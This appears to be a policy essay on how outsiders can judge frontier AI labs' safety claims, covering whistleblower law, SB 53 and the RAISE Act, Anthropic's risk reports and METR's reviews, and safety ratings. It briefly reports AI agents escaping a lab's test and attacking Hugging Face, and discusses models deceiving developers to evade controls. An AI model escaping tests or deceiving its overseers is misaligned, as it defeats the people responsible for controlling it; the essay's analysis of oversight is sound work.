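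Insiders' accounts often come out years after the events they describe. Wynn-Williams published hers almost eight years after she left Facebook. Sutskever's account of his complaint about Altman took nearly two years and a lawsuit to become public. Warnings this late can help outsiders judge a lab's character, but they rarely help anyone deal with the model that prompted them.

### What silence is worth

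Suppose *n* people inside a lab know of a serious problem, and each independently has a probability *p* of telling the public about it. Then

chance of silence = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten people know about a problem and each has a 5% chance of speaking, the chance that nobody speaks is about 60% (0.95^10). If each has a 30% chance, it is about 3%. The table adds other group sizes and shows how much silence should lower an outsider's initial 50% belief that there is a problem, assuming that nobody speaks if there isn't one. All the numbers are invented.

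| People who know | Chance of silence if each speaks with probability 5% | Belief in the problem after silence | Chance of silence if each speaks with probability 30% | Belief in the problem after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 47% | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Staff silence is good evidence about matters that many people know, such as whether a lab tests its models at all, but poor evidence about those a lab confines to a few people, including its most sensitive security problems.

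Outsiders know neither *n* nor *p*, and uncertainty about *p* weakens the evidence from silence further. Suppose ten people would know about a problem, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that staff feel free to speak, with a 30% chance that each does, or are afraid to, with a 5% chance. If there is a problem, the chance that all ten stay silent is the average of 3% and 60%, about 31%, so silence lowers the outsider's belief in a problem only from 50% to 24%. Using the average probability of speaking, 17.5%, would give a 15% chance of silence and a belief of 13%, which is too reassuring.

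The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but they all see the same dismissals. If the October firings cut each person's chance of speaking from 30% to 5%, outsiders would notice no change at a lab that was already quiet, but the chance they should assign to a hidden problem known to ten people would rise from 3% to 37%. Employees also often wait for someone else to go first, so one public warning may bring several more.

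### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower law can make staff more likely to speak out by making it harder to punish those who do. It mostly protects reports to officials and managers, and much less often protects public statements.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.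 Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold is too high, and for most dangers they are right. But the second ground is broader than it looks, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A covered employee at OpenAI who saw the company ignoring its framework before the Hugging Face attack could have reported that without having to predict a disaster. An engineer outside the safety teams would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law.

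SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient, so it would probably not protect Korbak's conversation with METR, even if OpenAI dismissed him solely for it. It might protect concerns he raised with his managers. If he could show that such a report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it can protect public statements, for instance when authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the danger is imminent. But it does not cover warnings about dangers that involve no breach of the rules, and a researcher working in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

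| Protection | Concerns it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Lesser dangers, staff outside safety roles, contractors, the press, evaluators |
| EU directive | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Dangers that break no listed rule; probably most staff outside the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security; breaches of federal law; security vulnerabilities | The press and evaluators |
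| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Public criticism on safety, despite any non-disparagement clause | Confidential information |

The last row is a company promise. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after the press exposed its exit terms. A former employee can quote these policies in a dispute, but the company still decides whether someone has broken its confidentiality rules, which is what OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about.

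Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let workers who suffer retaliation for reporting to Congress, federal officials or their own managers get their jobs back with double back pay. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, which Meta used against Wynn-Williams. Unlike the SEC's scheme for securities fraud, the bill offers no reward for reporting, which may matter to someone who would be giving up millions in equity.

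The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

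A different federal bill could weaken the protection that staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most capable models, would have replaced California's frontier safety law, SB 53, with federal rules. The bill's final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for employees survived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

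## Compliance that companies report about themselves

SB 53 protects certain employees who report that a lab is ignoring its own safety framework. Few report this publicly, so outsiders usually have to take a lab's word that it followed its framework.

A lab sets a threshold in its framework, for instance the point at which a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It then tests the model, decides whether the results cross the threshold, adds safeguards if they do, and reports that it followed the framework. The lab controls every step, and outsiders can check only parts of the process.

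| Step | What the lab decides | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Its wording, and when to change it | Old and new versions of the framework, if the lab keeps both online |
| Tests | Which tests to run, on which version of the model | Released models only |
| Judgement | Whether the results cross the threshold | The lab's summary of its reasons |
| Safeguards | Which to apply, and to which users and staff | Safeguards on the public product |
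| Report | What to include and how to put it | Whether the report came out, and when |

Doubt about any step lowers confidence in the final result. If the five steps are independent, an outsider who is 90% confident that each one went well should be only about 59% confident that all of them did (0.9^5).

### Who words the threshold

Whether a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research depends heavily on the wording. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. An acceleration was dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in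 one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

By August 2026 Anthropic had changed its wording. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as expecting trouble from "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This is easier to understand, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since effective compute is hard to measure. But readers have to guess which measure of progress Anthropic means, which years set the old rate, and whether a speed-up from hiring or new data counts.

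These choices can determine the answer. METR's November estimate of 1.9 covers every cause of the speed-up. Dividing it by the 1.2 that Anthropic might have reached without AI gives about 1.6 for AI alone. Both estimates are below 2, but the interval around the first extends to 2.8.

Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

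According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the point where that work is due.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a lab reaches a conclusion when its tests no longer help. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk from automated research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and so could not automate AI research. Because Anthropic understands AI research best and treats it as an early proxy for other sciences, it concluded that the risk was low in those sciences too.

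Models had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests couldn't show that a new model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead.

The survey's crucial question, which METR saw, was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such answers leave the risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR wanted an option for "very unlikely", below 1%, or a box where staff could write any percentage.

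Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic disclosed this to METR, which objected in its original review that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

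Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. In an invented example, 6 of 16 staff believe a model meets the threshold, but 2 of them tick the wrong box, as does 1 of the 10 who don't believe it. The survey therefore records 5 people saying the model meets the threshold. If the company goes back to only those 5, it finds the one false alarm and the count falls to 4. If it goes back to everyone, it finds all three mistakes and the count rises to 6. METR received only summaries of the real conversations, but saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone.

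The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety standard above the one then in force, and its introduction stated that staff answers would help rule that standard in or out. A heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these flaws minor.

METR also doubted, because of its own experiments, that staff can judge how much AI can do. In a trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. This is good evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their work. But those programmers overrated AI, whereas the worry about Anthropic's survey is that staff underrated it.

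METR's objection to the argument itself would apply even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of AI research. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, the research would not be fully automated, but it could still go much faster, with the dangers that Anthropic's threshold is supposed to catch. METR also noted the lack of an argument that AI research would be automated earlier than dangerous work in other fields, such as biology.

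METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The public used Opus 4.6 only after Anthropic had released it, so customers would have been the first to find out if the company had been wrong. Outsiders don't get that kind of evidence about a model that a lab keeps to itself.

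The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its final drafts on 27 April and published in May. The review's conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had in limited release.

### Two versions of the August report

In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

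The public sentence was not false, since the estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a spread made up for this example), there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but few people who read "not yet" would guess it was anywhere near 40%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

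The public version did include a warning. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers could not tell from this how close to the line the company thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a useful early warning has to come while the risk is still low. Anthropic could therefore have assessed the risk correctly but misjudged whether its models had crossed the threshold in its own policy. The review became public nearly four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had trained two newer models.

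Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the private version, since a company that wanted to hide the difference would not have done so. It also did not have to let METR publish a review that disagreed with it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report but had not, and he thought it should do so next time.

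METR's checks on the August report also varied in depth. For the section on research, METR had weeks of access to Anthropic's data. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger that models might act against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers in that position can find a bad argument, but they would have difficulty noticing that Anthropic had left out an inconvenient test.

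The further report McCandlish promised will also cover how well Anthropic is complying with its policy, according to ETV Bharat. That will again be Anthropic's own judgement, unless it lets someone outside the company check the private version.

### Lapses that labs admit

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had broken the previous version in small ways. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, standard techniques might also have got slightly better performance out of the model, so Anthropic may have underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic concluded that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

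Outsiders could not have discovered any of these lapses. The admission is mild evidence that someone at Anthropic was really checking, since a company that only wanted to look good could have kept quiet about three days. It is much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, because the company chose what to look for and judged how serious its own mistakes were.

The eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 400,000 chats a day went unscreened. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers because the company can identify them, but outsiders reached Mythos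 Preview through a contractor's access that same April.

For eleven months, anyone at Anthropic who told outsiders that these safeguards were fully in place would have been sincere but wrong. Honesty isn't enough to fix this kind of error, so someone has to test whether the safeguards are running.

### Breaches that outsiders allege

Outsiders can prove a breach most easily when a lab has promised to publish something by a certain date, because they can check this without inside access. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI did not publish its new framework until August.

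The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI was much harder to prove. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large labs to follow their own frameworks, so the release would have broken the law if the allegation was true.

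OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded that its framework was ambiguously worded. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a lab only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

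Anyone can read OpenAI's framework and see that the company treated the model as High risk. Outsiders can't determine whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI chose the tests and its own experts interpreted the results. The Midas Project could be right about the framework's wording, but its case could still fail if the model did lack that autonomy.

A company also benefits from unclear drafting in its own safety framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. A lab that writes "and" where it could have written "or" may halve its obligations, and one that leaves the wording ambiguous can decide later what it meant.

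The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its silence is not evidence that OpenAI complied, because outsiders would see the same silence whether the office had examined the complaint and found nothing or had never examined it.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act make labs file

California's SB 53 is the first American law to turn a lab's voluntary framework into a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

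| Duty of a large lab | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, with a yearly review; the lab must explain major changes within 30 days | Much the same |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and any role for outside evaluators | Much the same |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
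| Where the reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 also requires labs to send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the only regular filings about the models labs use internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. A lab must send one every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies. The law doesn't require the lab to attach the assessment or the test results, so if a lab concluded that its internal models posed little risk, the state could receive only the lab's own summary of that conclusion.

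Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, read the companies' summaries. The public can't request these summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. This is reasonable, since a description of how an unreleased model might escape could help a thief. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not to check whether a summary is true. An official who doubted a summary would have no other account to compare it with.

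SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer was not testing for it. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if it met the test for deception. If a foreign government quietly copied a model's weights, that would probably not count.

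From January 2027, the Californian office must publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies. Knowing whether there were 2 reports or 200 will be useful, but readers won't be able to tell which labs reported incidents and which kept quiet.

### What a fine adds when nobody inspects

Both laws forbid false statements. Under SB 53, a large lab may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it is following its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue.

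The August risk report shows how hard that would be to enforce. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true, and Anthropic could say it had warned readers of its falling confidence. Anyone arguing that the sentence was misleading would need the private version, which outsiders know about because Anthropic had shown it to METR. The miscounted answer in February was wrong, but it looks like an honest mistake, and METR still agreed with the conclusion the survey supported.

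Fines are a weak deterrent against false statements. If a lab has a 5% chance of having to pay a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $50,000. Anthropic has signed leases worth $417 billion, so even a fine it was sure to pay would hardly affect its decision on whether to delay a model by a month. A public finding that a lab had lied would hurt it much more, especially if customers or shareholders then sued, but that also depends on someone discovering the lie.

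Even without inspectors, fines for false statements give a company's lawyers a reason to question a claim before it is published, and an employee who refuses to sign a false one can cite the law. Fines should make a claim of compliance slightly better evidence by discouraging lies, but they can't discourage false claims that the lab believes.

Suppose 100 labs follow their frameworks and 100 don't. Of the labs that follow theirs, 95 say so. Of the 100 that don't, 60 are unaware of it, as Anthropic was with its classifiers, and 40 know. With no penalty, 90% of the unaware labs and 90% of those that know claim to comply.

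| Invented situation | Non-compliant labs that claim to comply | A 50% belief that a lab complies becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 90 | 51% |
| A fine stops half of the lies | 72 | 57% |
| A fine stops all of the lies | 54 | 64% |
| A fine stops all of the lies, and inspectors find half of the mistakes | 27 | 78% |

On these numbers, a perfect deterrent against lying does about as much as an inspector who finds half of the honest mistakes. The result depends on what share of rule-breaking labs know they are breaking their rules, which nobody has measured. If nearly all of them know, fines matter more.

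Because labs can be fined for breaking their frameworks or making misleading statements, they also have a reason to write loose frameworks and say less. Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever the motive for this change, a court could hold the company only to the commitments.

Some of this may change, because several newer rules would bring in outside auditors. For now, groups like METR get access at the companies' discretion, under arrangements far less independent than those for bank examiners, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). New York has put the department that supervises its banks in charge of the RAISE Act, and that department already employs people who know how to examine a company's books.

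California's Attorney General can demand a lab's records once he has grounds to suspect a false statement. SB 53 helps him a little by requiring a lab that redacts its published documents to describe what kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. Labs may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

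## How safety ratings score what they cannot see

Many more people see a lab's safety grade than read its safety framework or notice what the framework leaves out. Raters work mostly from documents the labs wrote, so they have to decide how to score a practice when a lab has published nothing about it. That decision can change a lab's place in a ranking without any new information about the lab.

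### From 37 indicators to one grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. It chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, mainly by their position on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it in for one more edition because the company was still investing in frontier research.

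Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows the grades of the top four companies.

| Domain | Indicators | One of the indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before release | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks | B- | C | C | D- |
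| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Monitoring and control of models in internal use | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the lab publishes its system prompts | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 37 | | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

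Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) came below them.

In April the Institute also emailed the companies a questionnaire, and five of the nine answered. Answering directly helps a company's grade, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

Seven outside experts, most of them academics, did the grading. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Every domain counts equally, so an indicator in Existential Safety, which has four indicators, counts on average two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing, which has ten.

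Some results were closer than the letter grades show. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table, because a C+ starts at 2.3, but the accompanying text calls it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain, for example, a single B in place of a C there would have raised OpenAI to a C+ overall. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a domain's C came from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F.

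The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It leaves out investment in weight security, which companies rarely disclose, and looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a poor substitute, since a lab could thoroughly test whether its model can hack other people's computers and still protect the model's weights badly.

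The Institute placed OpenAI first in Risk Assessment for the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. About five weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests and attacked Hugging Face. The grade may still have been fair, because the domain covers how well a lab looks for dangerous abilities, not how safely it runs the tests. But someone who saw OpenAI ranked first for "risk assessment" could easily have expected it to run its tests safely too.

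### Four ways to treat a missing fact

A rater who can't find a fact can score the gap as a failure, accept whatever the company says, leave the item out, or give a range that covers the possible answers. Most ratings mix these methods.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scores a practice missing from a company's safety framework as a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, compares twelve companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, and 100% if the framework fulfils it to the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. These figures predate Anthropic's rewrite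 of its policy in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not the system cards or research papers. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card may record something the lab did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but if its framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it.

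This rule is reasonable, but it makes a score of 0% easy to misread. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, though several of the twelve are large listed companies, which normally employ internal auditors. The score means that a company's framework gives internal auditors no role. They may have none in practice either, but the framework alone can't show that.

Suppose one lab follows nine out of ten good practices but writes down only four of them, while another follows five and writes down all five. A rating that counts only written practices, and weights them equally, would give the more careful lab 40% and the less careful one 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

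Raters also accept the risk of giving a lab too much credit, because they take its promises at face value. xAI's framework committed it to sharing its test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A rater who reads only the framework would still give xAI credit for the promise. SaferAI also checks whether a process exists but not whether it is any good, so a lab can score well with a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful lab that writes little from a careless one that promises a lot.

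Stein-Perlman (2025) ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of seven companies, largely on his own. He gave each company percentage scores based on public information about what it was doing. On planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon, Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. OpenAI may well have had such plans, but a company gets little credit on a scorecard like this for plans it hasn't published.

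One row of the scorecard covered the protection of weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, a standard close to RAND's SL5. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies 0%. Since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the low scores are probably about right. But better security could not have raised a lab's score much unless the lab also told people about it. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it now shows how the labs looked more than a year ago.

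In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a post announcing a rebuilt version of the scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he still thought the numbers much better than nothing. One reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI answers that question for single criteria by describing what each level requires, but an overall 34% is an average of 65 such judgements and doesn't show what is missing.

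Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) mostly avoids scoring what it cannot see by grading disclosure itself. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nearly all of which measure whether the company has made some fact public. One is whether the company discloses its measures against theft of its model weights. A lab with weak security could earn credit on that indicator by describing its security honestly, while a lab with excellent security deserves none if it has published nothing about it. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14.

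The Future of Life Institute accepts official reports as accurate, does not score the security of model weights, and leaves much of the rest to individual reviewers. In the Governance and Accountability domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although the Institute cites a documented case of retaliation there against someone who reported a sexual assault. Other indicators may explain the difference, but on this evidence a company with a known failure can score higher than one with no record.

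None of the four ratings gives a range for its overall scores. METR gave a range when it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and the Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits would attach a degree of confidence to each finding.

| Rating | What it grades | Treatment of a missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices, from public documents and a survey | Drops weight security; accepts official reports; otherwise leaves it to each reviewer |
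| SaferAI's ratings | Promises in safety frameworks | Scores it 0%; accepts promises at face value |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | Gives no credit, because disclosure is the thing it grades |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices, from public information | Gives little or no credit |

### What each method rewards

When raters give zero points for anything a lab doesn't disclose, publishing can't lower the lab's score, so the lab has a reason to publish something. The rule is also predictable and hard to dispute. Cloudflare, an internet services company, openly uses it in its own rubric, which draws on privacy policies, model cards and other public documents. It makes no assumptions about what labs leave undisclosed.

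Promises are the easiest thing for a lab to publish. SaferAI partly guards against this by giving fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". But SB 53's fines give labs a reason to write "may", and probably a stronger one than SaferAI gives them to write "will", since a public finding of a breach would hurt a lab more than losing a few points on a scorecard.

Safety ratings that take a company's word reward confidence. A lab that searches for its own mistakes and reports them, as Anthropic did with its classifier gap, can look worse than one that never searched.

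If a rater drops an item because too few labs publish anything about it, a lab gains nothing by publishing first. Suppose Google DeepMind published the results of an outside test of its weight security while its rivals published nothing. The Institute might still find too little to compare, in which case DeepMind would have given attackers information without improving its score. Labs with poor security benefit most from this rule, as long as other labs publish nothing either.

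Giving each lab a range of grades would reward it for proving that its security is good, because strong evidence would remove the bottom of the range, while a press release would leave the range as wide as before. In theory, ranges could lead most labs to publish evidence. If readers assume that a silent lab has the middle grade, 2.15 on the Institute's scale, then labs that can prove a better grade will publish. Readers will work out that the remaining labs' grades lie between 0 and 2.15 and assume about 1.1, which gives the better labs in this group a reason to publish too. This would continue until only the worst labs stayed silent.

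In practice this process would probably stall early for security. It requires labs to be able to prove their grade easily, but a convincing test of weight security costs money and may reveal weaknesses. It also requires readers to think less of a lab that stays silent, but many people won't notice that anything is missing.

### Adding a seventh domain

The following calculation starts from the Future of Life Institute's published scores, but the Institute did not make it, and the seventh domain is invented. Suppose the index had one more domain, for how well a lab actually protects its weights and internal systems. Nobody outside the labs knows the grade *s*, which could be anything from 0 to 4.3. Since all domains count equally,

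new score = (6 × published score + *s*) ÷ 7

Anthropic's lowest possible result is (6 × 2.66 + 0) ÷ 7, or 2.28, and its highest is (6 × 2.66 + 4.3) ÷ 7, or 2.89. The table compares this range with the other three ways of treating the missing grade. The column on taking the company's word is calculated as if every lab described its own security as worth an A- (3.7).

| Company | Security left out | Silence scored 0 | Company's word taken | Range |
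| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.81 | 2.28–2.89 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.95 | 2.48 | 1.95–2.57 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.72 | 2.25 | 1.72–2.34 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.66 | 1.13–1.75 |

The ranges of the top three overlap, so their order is no longer settled. OpenAI would pass Anthropic if its security grade were more than 2.28 points higher than Anthropic's (six times the 0.38 gap between them), for instance if OpenAI deserved an A- and Anthropic a D+. Google DeepMind would pass OpenAI if it deserved an A- and OpenAI a C, but it could pass Anthropic only with something like an A against an F.

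Anthropic would stay ahead of Meta whatever security grades the two received. Even with an A+, Meta would score only 1.75, while Anthropic's worst case is 2.28. OpenAI would also stay ahead of Meta, because its worst case is higher than Meta's best. Google DeepMind would lose its lead over Meta only if Meta got an A+ and DeepMind an F.

The first three methods all keep the published order, but only because the calculation treats every lab alike, so the ranking looks more solid than it is. If OpenAI said nothing about its security and scored 0, while a rater accepted DeepMind's claim to an A-, DeepMind would lead by 2.25 to 1.95, even though nobody would know any more about either company's security.

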